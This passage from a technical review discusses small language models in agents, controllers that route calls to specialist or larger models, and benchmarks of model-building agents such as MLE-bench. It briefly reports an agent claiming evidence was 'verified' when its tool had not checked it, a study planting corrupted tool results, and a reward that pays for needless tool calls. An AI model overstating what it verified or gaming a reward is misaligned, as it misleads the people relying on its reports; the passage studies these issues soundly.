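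"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues for small models on grounds of capability, suitability and cost. It points out that new small models match the large ones of a few years earlier. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, equalled 30-billion-parameter models on tests of common sense and code while running about 15 times as fast. The paper also argues that an agent's prompts already confine a general model to a small part of what it can do, and that the surrounding code needs answers in one exact format every time, which fine-tuning can teach. It estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning it takes a few GPU-hours. The paper recommends agents that combine small models with a large one for open conversation and general reasoning.

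"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" calls small models "necessarily more economical" for most of an agent's calls, which is too strong. The 10- to 30-fold ratio compares only the per-call costs, $n$ and $g$, and a job with few calls may never save enough to cover the upfront cost $B$. The claim is more likely to hold for a small model that works without fine-tuning, since $B$ is then little more than the cost of testing it.

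Belcak and colleagues also give a procedure for converting an existing agent:

1. Log the agent's calls, apart from those that talk directly to a person. Record the prompts, answers and tool calls, encrypt the logs and remove the names of their sources.
2. Clean the data by removing or masking personal and confidential details. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small model.
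3. Cluster the calls to find tasks that recur, such as working out what a user wants or summarising one type of document.
4. Choose a candidate model for each task, considering its abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each model on the examples of its task. Engineers can save computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest fixed, a method called LoRA. They can also train the small model to copy the large one's answers, which is called distillation.
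6. Retrain the models from time to time on new data, along with the router that decides which model gets which call, and go back to the second or fourth step.

The paper estimates that small models could take over about 60% of the calls in the open-source agent MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. These are forecasts based on the researchers' judgment of what kinds of calls each agent makes, and they did not replace any calls. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) predicts that the cost per successful task will typically fall 10- to 30-fold, but the values in its comparison table are illustrative, and readers are meant to replace them with their own measurements.

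### Conversions that researchers have measured

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested the idea on Wactorz, a home-automation system already in use. Its agent makes five kinds of call, and the most expensive turns a request such as "turn off the TV" into commands for particular devices. This call accounted for 81% of the spending on hosted models, because its prompt lists every device in the house. It was not the hardest call, and a 12-billion-parameter model got it right 95.7% of the time, compared with 99.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. The best all-round local model was clearly worse than the hosted ones only at writing code.

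The system then ran live on 46 tasks. It completed 40 for \$2.47 when Sonnet 5 handled every call, 39 for \$0.70 when Sonnet 5 only planned and wrote code, and 36 with no hosted model. One person judged the results and knew which set-up had produced them.

The experiment did not include fine-tuning, so it tests whether existing small models can take over calls and provides little evidence about narrow models built for the purpose. It also counts local calls as free. The mixed set-up saved about four cents a task, so a local machine at an assumed price of \$4,000 would pay for itself after about 104,000 tasks, which would take a household that makes 50 requests a day almost six years.

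Wang fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for an agent that helps home-care agencies fill shifts. The agent decides whether to offer a shift to each caregiver, and it makes up to 1,000 of these decisions at a time. The training data was 11,621 decisions that GPT-5.4-nano had made in real use. The cost per thousand decisions fell from between \$1.90 and \$7.70 to an estimated \$0.19 to \$0.38, and the median wait fell from 7.1 seconds to 2.9. A professional scheduler reviewed 192 cases without knowing which model had made each decision. After the cases were weighted to match the full test set, the small model was right 88.8% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 86.6%.

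However, the small model made more wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections than the original. It approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, up from 19.9%, and rejected 2.4% of those the scheduler would have approved, down from 9.8%. Based on these rates, the original model is still the better choice if a wrong approval is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The small model had not yet handled live requests, and the cost estimate assumes a GPU that is never idle.

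Wang recommends settling the agent's behavior on a large model before switching to a small one. An early version of the agent approved only 2 of 49 candidates, and changing one line of the prompt raised that to 40. If the team had already switched to a small model, a correction like that could have required another round of training.

The training itself can be quick. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), 4 hours and 25 minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU raised the number of customer-service tasks a 27-billion-parameter model solved from 31 to 100 out of 114. The model learned from 207 conversations in which Claude Opus 5.5 had solved the customer's problem, and the cost of those conversations also belongs in $B$.

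### Objections to converting

One objection is that general models keep getting cheaper, so the savings shrink before the narrow model has paid for itself. If the price of a call halves every year and the number of calls stays constant, the company's entire future bill equals about 1.44 years of spending at today's price. With the invented figures, a job of 120,000 calls a year would pass the 202,000 calls needed to break even at today's price in twenty months, but its whole future bill would be about \$1,730, less than the \$2,000 needed to build the detector. The main reply is that building gets cheaper too. If $B$ and $g$ both fall tenfold and $n$ stays the same, break-even moves only from 202,000 calls to about 222,000. Some operators' bills also don't fall, because they move to the newest models, which Wang observes have become more expensive to run.

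Belcak and colleagues address a related objection, that providers can keep a general model busy with requests from many users while a specialised one sits idle. They reply that better scheduling software reduces the problem and set-up costs are falling, but accept that the question remains open. The hospital's idle processor suggests that small users should take the objection seriously.

Another objection is that small models fail on unusual inputs. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can make a model reliable enough for its task, and that agents break problems into steps too simple to need broad understanding. The evidence is mixed. After Brom fine-tuned Laya on Portuguese requests, it scored 97.3% in Portuguese against Jev's 95.0%, but only 57.1% in Amharic against Jev's 90.5%. Even a simple step can receive an odd request. When Kasnesis and colleagues asked for devices the house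 did not have, one small model operated a different device 87.2% of the time. But the large model also failed in live use. Asked to turn on the living-room lights when the door opened, it switched on every light in the house, while the set-ups with local models replied that there was no door sensor.

A narrow model can score high accuracy and still miss every case that should fail. A fine-tuned model in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) cost 46% to 76% less than hosted models and was 90.6% accurate on one pass-or-fail judgement, but it passed all 53 cases, including the five that should have failed.

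Sharma and Mehta's remedy is to have the small model answer by default and pass a request to a large model when its confidence is low. If it passes on a fraction $f$ of requests, the saving per call is $(1-f)g - n$. With the invented prices and $f$ at 20%, the safeguard is affordable because break-even rises only to about 253,000 calls. The safeguard works only if the small model's confidence is low when its answer is wrong. Brom found that a confidence threshold set on clean text no longer gave the intended accuracy on text with ordinary typing errors.

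The last objection is that a fleet of narrow models takes labor to maintain. Hosted models need upkeep too, as Mansuri and colleagues point out, because providers change and withdraw them and a hospital must then validate its system again. But someone still has to monitor and retrain each narrow model. Dashore and colleagues trained one model to act as all five agents in their chatbot because separate models are harder to maintain. If other companies do the same, there will be fewer narrow models than the price of calls alone would justify, at least until agents can maintain the models as well as build them.

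## Experiments with language models that call specialist models

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to decide which narrow models to run for each request. ChatGPT chose from the models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish trained models with written descriptions. Shen and colleagues had three reasons for this design: ChatGPT at the time handled only text, some requests need several models in a particular order, and fine-tuned specialists still beat general models at some tasks.

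Other researchers were attaching tools to language models at about the same time. Toolformer trained a language model to write tagged calls to outside programs into its own text. Visual ChatGPT gave a chat model access to image models, and ViperGPT turned a question about a picture into steps of Python code. Hugging Face had its own developer tool, Transformers Agent. Unlike these systems, HuggingGPT chose models from a large public collection by their descriptions alone, so it could use a newly published model without any change to the prompts.

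### One request through HuggingGPT's four stages

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the system to read an image file. The image shows an invoice number.

The first stage is task planning. ChatGPT receives the request, a list of 24 permitted task types and a few worked examples, and fills in a template for each task it thinks the request needs. Here it planned two:

| Task | Type | Depends on | Input |
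|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Image to text | Nothing | The image file |
| 1 | Text to speech | Task 0 | Whatever text task 0 produces |

The text does not exist yet, so the plan holds a placeholder for it.

The next step is to select a model for each task. The software keeps the models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and puts the descriptions of the top few into a prompt. ChatGPT then picks one and gives a reason. For task 0 it picked TrOCR, which reads printed text, because TrOCR's developers had fine-tuned it on SROIE, a collection of scanned receipts. The image-to-text type also includes captioning models, which would probably have described the invoice without reading out the number. For task 1 ChatGPT picked the speech model FastSpeech 2.

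In the execution stage, the software ran TrOCR first and got back "INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305". It replaced the placeholder with this text and sent the text to FastSpeech 2, which produced an audio file. The software runs tasks in parallel when they don't depend on each other, as it did with the video and speech models when another user asked for a dubbed video of an astronaut.

ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their outputs, and writes an answer. It gave the user the invoice number, the location of the audio file and the names of both models.

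ChatGPT also has to settle disagreements between specialists at this stage. In another example, a user asked what the animal in a photo was and what it was doing. An image classifier gave "tiger" a score of 0.89, while a captioning model described a zebra lying on a rock. A question-answering model scored "sitting" at 0.83 and "laying down" at 0.74. ChatGPT answered that a tiger was lying down, rejecting the caption's animal and choosing the posture with the lower score. It had each specialist's confidence scores, but no record of how often each one was right.

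### How well the controllers planned

Shen and colleagues tested planning on 3,497 requests, for which GPT-4 had written reference plans. Of these, 1,450 needed one task, 1,917 a sequence of tasks and 130 a plan with branches. They scored only the types of task in each plan and ignored the inputs. On single tasks, GPT-3.5 chose the right type 52.6% of the time, compared with 23.9% for Vicuna-7B and 6.5% for Alpaca-7B, two small open models. Some of these errors may be GPT-4's, since a correct plan was marked wrong if it differed from a faulty reference.

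Human experts therefore wrote plans for another 46, harder requests. GPT-4 got 41.4% of the sequences and 58.3% of the branching plans right, while GPT-3.5 got 18.2% and 20.8%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on single tasks rose from 43.3% when the worked examples in its prompt covered two types of task to 52.8% when they covered ten. Having more than about four examples made little difference.

Three experts also rated the system on 130 requests. They judged whether each plan and choice of model would run, whether it suited the request, and whether the final answer gave the user what they asked for.

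| Controller | Plan runs | Plan makes sense | Chosen model runs | Choice makes sense | Request satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.2% | 78.5% | 93.9% | 84.3% | 63.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.4% | 58.4% | – | – | 15.6% |
| Alpaca-13B | 51.0% | 32.2% | – | – | 6.9% |

If GPT-3.5's planning and selection mistakes were independent, about 66% of requests would have had both a sensible plan and a sensible choice of model. This is close to the 63% that satisfied the user, so these mistakes could account for most of the failures. This is only a rough guess, because the paper does not break down the failures.

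These scores and much of the division of labor reflect the models of early 2023. Nine of the 24 task types concern language, and ChatGPT could already do most of them itself, including summarising, translating and answering questions. General multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can now caption and classify pictures, answer questions about them and read documents. Some also produce speech or images, and a model with image input and speech output could handle the whole invoice request. Specialists probably keep more of an advantage where the output has to be exact, as in segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object. A general model that can do a task may still do it worse or at greater cost than a specialist, and HuggingGPT's tests did not compare the two.

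### A small controller that calls larger models

HuggingGPT used a large general model to direct smaller specialists, whereas *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used a small one, the 8-billion-parameter Orchestrator, to direct larger models. Several of the *ToolOrchestra* researchers had written the position paper in favor of small language models in agents, so they were not neutral about the outcome.

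Orchestrator can use web search, search of local files, a Python sandbox and functions for particular jobs, such as looking up a flight. It can also call four general models, the strongest of which is GPT-5, and models that specialise in code or mathematics. Orchestrator makes a call, reads the result and decides what to do next, for up to 50 turns, whereas HuggingGPT wrote its whole plan at the start.

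A pilot study showed why a prompt alone might not be enough. Su and colleagues gave two untrained controllers a choice of four models and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost on 300 hard questions. Qwen3-8B, the model that later became Orchestrator, sent 73% of its calls to GPT-5, the most expensive option. GPT-5 sent 98% of its calls to itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini.

They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. For each attempt $\tau$, the software lists how many times the controller called each tool, whether it solved the task, the cost with a minus sign and the time taken with a minus sign. It rescales each entry across the attempts at that task, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. Call the rescaled list $\tilde{M}^{\tau}$. A second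 list, $P$, holds the user's weights for the same entries, each between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} \tilde{M}^{\tau} \cdot P & \text{if the attempt solves the task,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0. The model makes three attempts at a task. The first solves it for 2 cents, the second solves it for 10 cents, and the third fails after spending 1 cent. Their rescaled cost scores are 0.89, 0 and 1. The two successful attempts get rewards of 1.44 and 1, and the failed one gets 0 even though it cost the least. The training method, GRPO, then subtracts the average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.04, 0.31 and −1.35. Training makes the first attempt much more likely, the second a little more likely and the third less likely.

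The weights on tools represent preferences. In the paper's example, an employee with confidential data on a company server prefers local search and models that the server can host, so those get a weight of 1 and outside services get 0. As a side effect, a solved attempt gets a higher reward for every extra call to a preferred tool, even an unnecessary one, and loses nothing for calling a tool with a weight of 0. Su and colleagues report that Orchestrator follows preferences better than six other controllers, but their measure also counts calls to preferred tools.

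Part of the training data came from an existing set of reasoning problems. The rest was about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten fields, such as medicine and rail travel, for which a language model had invented the databases and tools. Su and colleagues varied the available tools and their prices across training examples so that the controller would not learn to rely on a fixed set.

### Scores and costs

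Su and colleagues tested on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has PhD-level questions in many subjects, and they used only the questions without images. FRAMES has 824 questions whose answers combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, an agent uses tools while talking to a customer of a phone company, shop or airline. In the table, "basic tools" are search, code execution and the special functions, and "model pool" adds the models that the controller can call. Cost and time are averages per question over HLE and FRAMES.

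| Controller and tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, model pool | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, basic tools | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, model pool | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
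| Qwen3-8B, model pool | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator, model pool | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Orchestrator beat GPT-5 with basic tools by 2.0 to 2.5 points on each benchmark, at under a third of the cost. The saving is more convincing than the gains in score, which are small. OpenAI had also reported a score of 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, higher than Orchestrator's. Su and colleagues could not reproduce that figure and attributed the gap to differences in implementation. The costs exclude training, which used 16 high-end processors, so a full comparison would include training in the upfront cost $B$ of the previous section.

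With the same pool, training raised Qwen3-8B's score on HLE from 30.6 to 37.1 and cut the cost of using it by two-thirds.

GPT-5's HLE score fell from 35.1 to 21.2 when it could call a pool of other models, because it gave much of the work to GPT-5-mini. Per task, it made 5.6 calls to GPT-5-mini and 2.7 to a second copy of itself. Claude Opus 4.1 improved with the same pool by relying on GPT-5, which it called 6.2 times per task. Access to good models can therefore raise or lower scores, depending on how the controller distributes the work.

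### What the pool contributed

Su and colleagues did not test removing only the specialists from the pool, but they counted the calls. Orchestrator made about 8.2 calls per task: about 4.6 to general models, 3.3 to search or code execution, and 0.3 to the models that specialise in code and mathematics. GPT-5 could also serve as a code writer, so some of its calls were for specialised work. If we applied the removal test from the section on the services forecast, we would expect to lose very little by taking away the code and mathematics models.

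Removing the strongest general model would probably reduce performance much more. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues gave Orchestrator a pool of models it was not trained with. This pool did not include GPT-5, and its strongest model was probably Claude Opus 4.1. Orchestrator scored 22.0 on HLE, 73.8 on FRAMES and 48.8 on τ²-Bench. On HLE and τ²-Bench, it scored two to three points higher than Opus 4.1 alone with basic tools. With the first pool, it had beaten GPT-5 by a similar margin. This suggests that the strongest model in the pool largely determines how well the system performs. FRAMES is an exception, with a gain of about ten points. Several models changed between the two pools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing GPT-5.

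The most specialised part of ToolOrchestra in regular use is its controller, and general components supply most of the system's ability, so it doesn't fit either the services reading or the infrastructure reading especially well. But it shows that a small trained model can save money by deciding when a large one is worth its price.

These experiments can measure what we gain by combining models on tasks that researchers have chosen, but not how much real work people organise this way. For the human ratings of HuggingGPT, the researchers picked a few task types from Hugging Face's list and wrote requests to match, so the requests suited the specialist models. Su and colleagues dropped any synthetic training task that a model could solve without taking an action.

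### Losses in communication

When the called model is a language model, the controller has to explain the problem to it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this need to communicate can reduce performance, using six-by-six mazes. In one condition, a single model received two partial maps of the maze, each with about half of the squares hidden, and could combine them to fill in the rest. In another, two copies of the same model received one partial map each and had to agree on every move by talking.

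The information was the same in both conditions, but almost all of the 32 models did clearly worse in pairs. Smaller models distilled from larger ones often had the largest drops in performance. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one gave positions as row then column and the other read them as column then row. Neither noticed, because the start and the goal look the same either way.

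Davidson and colleagues deliberately gave the models no common format. A tool call with declared arguments would prevent a mix-up over coordinates, so their result probably overstates the loss in a system like HuggingGPT. They also tested only general models, working as equal partners. In one of their remedies, a stronger model wrote the first few messages and then handed over to a weaker one, which removed much of the loss. This resembles the usual arrangement with a strong controller.

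### Knowing when to trust a specialist

A good final score doesn't show whether a controller could identify which of its sources were reliable. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models put in charge of diagnostic tools fail to use them consistently. The finding comes from Kim's experiment on the simulated chemical plant, where a simple specialist did better alone than language models that were given its verdict.

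Kim's counts show where the combination lost. With 150 runs of the plant and seven language models, there were 1,050 cases. This table groups them by whether the language model was right without help and whether the specialist was right.

| Right before combining | Cases | Right after combining |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 |
| Specialist only | 295 | 155 |
| Language model only | 99 | 84 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 |
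| Total | 1,050 | 813 |

Following the specialist every time would have given 875 right answers. The language models got 149 of these wrong but got 87 others right, for a total of 813. In 140 of the 149 cases, the language model's first answer was wrong and its final answer was still wrong, even though the specialist was right. Wrong advice from the specialist spoiled only 15 of the language models' right answers.

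When only one of the two was right, it was the specialist about three times out of four. A language model that couldn't tell when the specialist was wrong should therefore have followed it every time. Being able to tell could have helped a lot, since a perfect judge choosing between the two answers would have been right 974 times, or 92.8%.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 96.6% of the specialist's useful corrections, but when it was right and the specialist was wrong, it kept its own answer only a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the useful corrections and kept all of its own right answers, so in effect it ignored the specialist. None of the seven models did well at both accepting useful corrections and keeping right answers.

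The evidence that combining does harm is weaker outside this simulated plant. Even there, the 95% interval for the shortfall runs from 0.7 to 12 percentage points. Kim also ran 22 eligible comparisons on two sets of bearing data. The combination was clearly better than the stronger source in one and clearly worse in three, and the other 18 were inconclusive. On a third set, the CWRU recordings, the combination was below the stronger source in all 28 estimates, but the specialists made too few mistakes there for a firm conclusion. Overall, adding a language model to a good specialist does not seem to improve it reliably.

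Other experiments have found that controllers rely too much on their tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with web search, a code executor and a second language model as tools, and corrupted what the tools returned. On average, the models adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68.0% of the time with web search. The false results often replaced answers that the models got right without tools.

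The two findings come from different situations, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Kim's prompt told the models that the specialist's prediction was a prior and not physical evidence, which invites some doubt. A web search usually returns facts that the model has no other way to check. The corrupted results were also planted, while Kim's specialist made its own mistakes. When Kim planted wrong verdicts on three sets of bearing data and one from a semiconductor etching tool, these verdicts also overturned some right answers. The common problem seems to be that a controller's trust in a source doesn't closely match the source's reliability.

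A controller can also misunderstand what a tool has checked. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash called a tool to verify evidence about wellness activities. The tool did not assess whether the locations were plausible, but the model still reported that the timestamps were verified and "in full alignment". This single case does not show how common the mistake is. A company's agent could make the same mistake with a bearing detector by taking "no bearing fault" to mean that the whole motor was healthy.

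### Attempts to make controllers judge better

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to try, but it made the models less likely to follow advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Kim told the models that both sources could be wrong and asked them to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported, without deferring automatically to either. Right answers spoiled by bad advice fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161, and overall accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.1%. When Kim also reminded each model of its earlier answer, bad advice no longer spoiled any right answers, but the models missed 215 of the 295 corrections and accuracy fell to 72.2%.

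Prompts did better in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, where asking the models to verify tool results made them adopt fewer corrupted results from all three tools. Accuracy with correct results stayed largely the same. Labeling sources by reliability helped somewhat with web search.

More computation may not solve this problem. When Kim let four of the models reason for longer, their unaided accuracy rose by 5.2 points, but their accuracy with the specialist's verdict rose by only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

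Better evidence helped on one of the bearing datasets. The models had first seen a general summary of the vibration, such as the share of energy in each frequency band. Kim then added the frequencies at which particular faults should appear and the strength of the signal there. In one case, a fault in the outer ring should have produced a peak near 107.3 Hz, and the data had one at 108.4 Hz, more than 23 times as strong as the background. With this information, wrong advice overturned right answers less often, by about 25 percentage points on average. The models now had physical evidence to set against the advice. On the chemical plant, Kim only grouped the existing measurements by subsystem, which added no new information and gave no clear benefit. (Agents that build models are a different case, and "An experiment on building predictors for unseen machines" covers what domain toolkits did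 for them.)

Training has had mixed results. The methods tried in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* brought limited gains, while Su and colleagues improved Qwen3-8B considerably by rewarding correct and cheap answers. But a controller could earn that reward by learning which model is usually best, without learning to recognise a bad answer. It would then still fail when a normally reliable specialist makes a mistake. Other methods learn from past cases which of two sources should decide a new one. Kim did not test such a method, so nobody knows how much of the gap between the specialist's 83.3% and the perfect judge's 92.8% it could close.

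## Benchmarks of agents that build predictive models

An agent that builds a narrow model has to understand the problem, prepare the data, write the training code and choose which attempt to deliver. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) tests all of this with 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where organisations post prediction problems and people compete to make the most accurate predictions. The problems include spotting toxic comments, predicting volcanic eruptions and estimating how fast mRNA vaccines break down.

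### What an agent has to do for a medal

The agent receives a description of the competition, training data with the answers and test data without them. It writes and runs programs, usually holding back part of the training data for validation, and submits a table with a prediction for every test case by the deadline. A grading program scores the predictions against the hidden answers and calculates where that score would have ranked on the competition's human leaderboard.

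The place on the leaderboard determines the medal, according to Kaggle's own rules:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, an agent must finish at least 200th for bronze and 14th for gold. In one with 90 teams, 36th place is enough for bronze. The headline result is the share of attempts that win any medal, so a bronze from either competition counts the same.

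The comparison with people is approximate. Kaggle doesn't usually publish the answers to its test data, so the benchmark often builds a new test set from the original training data. When it does, the agents are scored on different cases from the people on the leaderboard.

OpenAI also rated each competition's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need to write a solution, not counting training time. *When Agents Train Algorithms* defines low complexity as under two hours, medium as two to ten and high as over ten. The 22 low-complexity competitions make up MLE-bench Lite, which is cheaper to run.

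### From 17% to 78%

According to *MLE-bench*, the best system in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview running in a harness called AIDE. It won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. OpenAI recommends giving agents 24 hours per attempt, with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one A10 graphics processor.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reports that o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions when it had eight attempts at each. If every attempt at every competition had an independent 16.9% chance of winning a medal, eight attempts would have won at least one in about 77% of competitions. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that o1-preview kept succeeding at the same competitions and had little chance at the rest.

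By April 2026, Disarray led the official *MLE-Bench* leaderboard, with medals in 77.8% of attempts. Its harness combines four language models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro Preview) and ran for 24 hours per competition. The leaderboard doesn't list hardware, and Disarray's developers published their grading reports but not their code. Their entry also has a tick in the "Known Leakage" column, probably because some competitions expose test answers by mistake. Most later papers use only some of the 75 competitions, so their scores are not directly comparable with this one.

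### How AIDE searches

AIDE treats the job as a search through a tree of programs, as del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science*, explain. Each point in the tree is a complete program that trains a model and makes predictions. The harness goes through these steps:

1. It asks the language model to draft several programs.
2. It runs each one and records either a validation score or an error message.
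3. It picks a program to work on. If the program crashed, the language model gets the error message and tries to fix it. Otherwise the harness picks the program with the best score and asks for an improvement.
4. It adds the new program to the tree as a branch of the old one, runs it, and returns to the third step until time runs out.
5. It submits the predictions of the program with the best validation score.

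Suppose the task is to detect bearing faults and AIDE starts with three draft programs. One scores 0.81, one scores 0.86 and one crashes. The language model fixes the one that crashed, which then scores 0.88. AIDE now tries to improve this program. If two attempts score 0.87 and 0.90, it continues from the one that scored 0.90.

Unlike classical AutoML, AIDE has no predefined search space, so its next candidate can be any program the language model can write.

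This search needs better programs to score higher than worse ones. Del Campo and colleagues adapted AIDE to plan an asteroid-mining mission, using models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. No attempt produced a valid plan that scored any points, so AIDE had only error messages to guide it.

Among later harnesses, MLE-STAR (2025) also improves its programs through repeated search and refinement. MLEvolve (2026) runs three candidates at once, keeps a searchable memory of past attempts, and can have the language model combine the best programs from several branches. It gradually shifts from trying new branches to refining the best ones.

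### Does a strong agent need all this machinery?

Much of this machinery exists because a language model that only returns text can't run the code it writes. Current models can work in a coding environment, where they read files, run commands and fix errors. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested how much the harness still adds beyond such an environment, using 30 MLE-bench competitions (5 of low, 21 of medium and 4 of high complexity). Every system had one A100 graphics processor, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of memory, and most runs used the open model GLM 5.2.

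The study first compared two ways of using the same model for up to six hours. In one, the model received an overview of the data and replied with a complete program, and the harness ran it and sent back any errors. In the other, the model worked directly in a coding environment. For strong models, the coding environment made a bigger difference than any other factor studied.

They then extended the time to 24 hours and compared four rules for linking short coding sessions together. Each session could start afresh, improve the latest program, improve the best program so far, or follow a rule called UCB1, which balances good scores against neglected branches. UCB1 gives every program $n$ in the tree the value

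$$R(n) = \frac{\text{rank}(n)}{V-1} + 0.75\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V+1)}{C(n)+1}}$$

and works on the program with the highest value. Here $V$ is the number of programs, $C(n)$ is how many times the harness has already tried to improve program $n$, and $\text{rank}(n)$ runs from 0 for the worst validation score to $V-1$ for the best. (A program also gets credit for the best score among its descendants.)

Suppose there are five programs. Three attempts to improve the best one produced worse programs, and the runner-up is a separate draft with no improvement attempts yet. The best program scores $1 + 0.50 = 1.50$ and the runner-up scores $0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75$, so UCB1 selects the runner-up, while a greedy rule would try to improve the best program a fourth time.

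The alternative to all four rules was a single 24-hour session, which Brilliantov and colleagues call Malena. The model decides what to try and when. It has tools for registering submissions, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background. If it stops early, the harness reports the remaining time and prompts it to continue.

The table shows the average percentage of human entries that each method beat across 29 competitions. "Chosen" is the submission with the best validation score, and "best" is the one that had the best score on the hidden test data.

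| Method | Chosen | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session (Malena) | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Short sessions, UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Short sessions, improve the best | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Short sessions, improve the latest | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Short sessions, start afresh | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

No search rule was significantly better than another. The long session won medals more often than any of them, by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points. But it also had extra tools, and the short sessions allowed only one full training run each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the model direct its own search.

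The last column shows the loss from overfitting to the validation data. Independent sessions produced a best submission about as good as Malena's but were much worse at identifying it. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this is because each session split the data differently, so the validation scores were not comparable. In a 12-hour test, starting every session from a shared validation set-up cut the gap between the best and chosen submissions from 5.4 points to 2.0, but the best submissions got worse and the chosen ones did not improve.

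Adding agents did not raise the medal rate. On 14 of the harder competitions, a single agent won medals in 55.7% of attempts. Encouraging it to delegate to other agents gave 45.2%, and running three agents side by side on the same machine gave 52.4%, though neither difference from the single agent was statistically significant. When the three could also message each other, the rate was clearly lower, at 33.3%.

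### Malena against published harnesses

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published harnesses with the same models, hardware and time limit. The table shows how often each system won a medal, in percent.

| Language model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 50.0 | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
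| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 | – | 20.0 | 22.2 | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena clearly outperformed all four more elaborate harnesses. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor's lead was within the margin of error. A more elaborate harness had a significant advantage only with Gemma 4, the weakest model. With that model, MLEvolve beat 42.9% of human entries and Malena beat 32.4%, though their medal rates were too close to distinguish.

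These results support the claim that strong models no longer need elaborate search programs on this benchmark. They are less decisive about whether Malena is better than its rivals, because its developers ran the comparison, with only three or four attempts per competition. They did fix bugs in the other harnesses and try alternative settings for some of them. (Engineers at Meta take a contrary view of harnesses, which "Agents that maintain recommendation and advertising models in production" covers.)

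Malena's harness is small but still affects its results. Without the tools for checking time and hardware and for managing background jobs, its medal rate on 29 competitions fell from 59.4% to 50.6%. Adding automatic time reminders also lowered the rate, to 48.9%.

With GLM 5.2, a Malena run used about \$12 of language-model tokens, compared with \$2 for AiScientist, because a long session resends its whole history at every step. Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours adds \$24 to \$85, so a Malena run costs roughly \$36 to \$97 in total. That is less than the \$200 assumed earlier for an agent-built detector, though the total excludes staff time and failed attempts.

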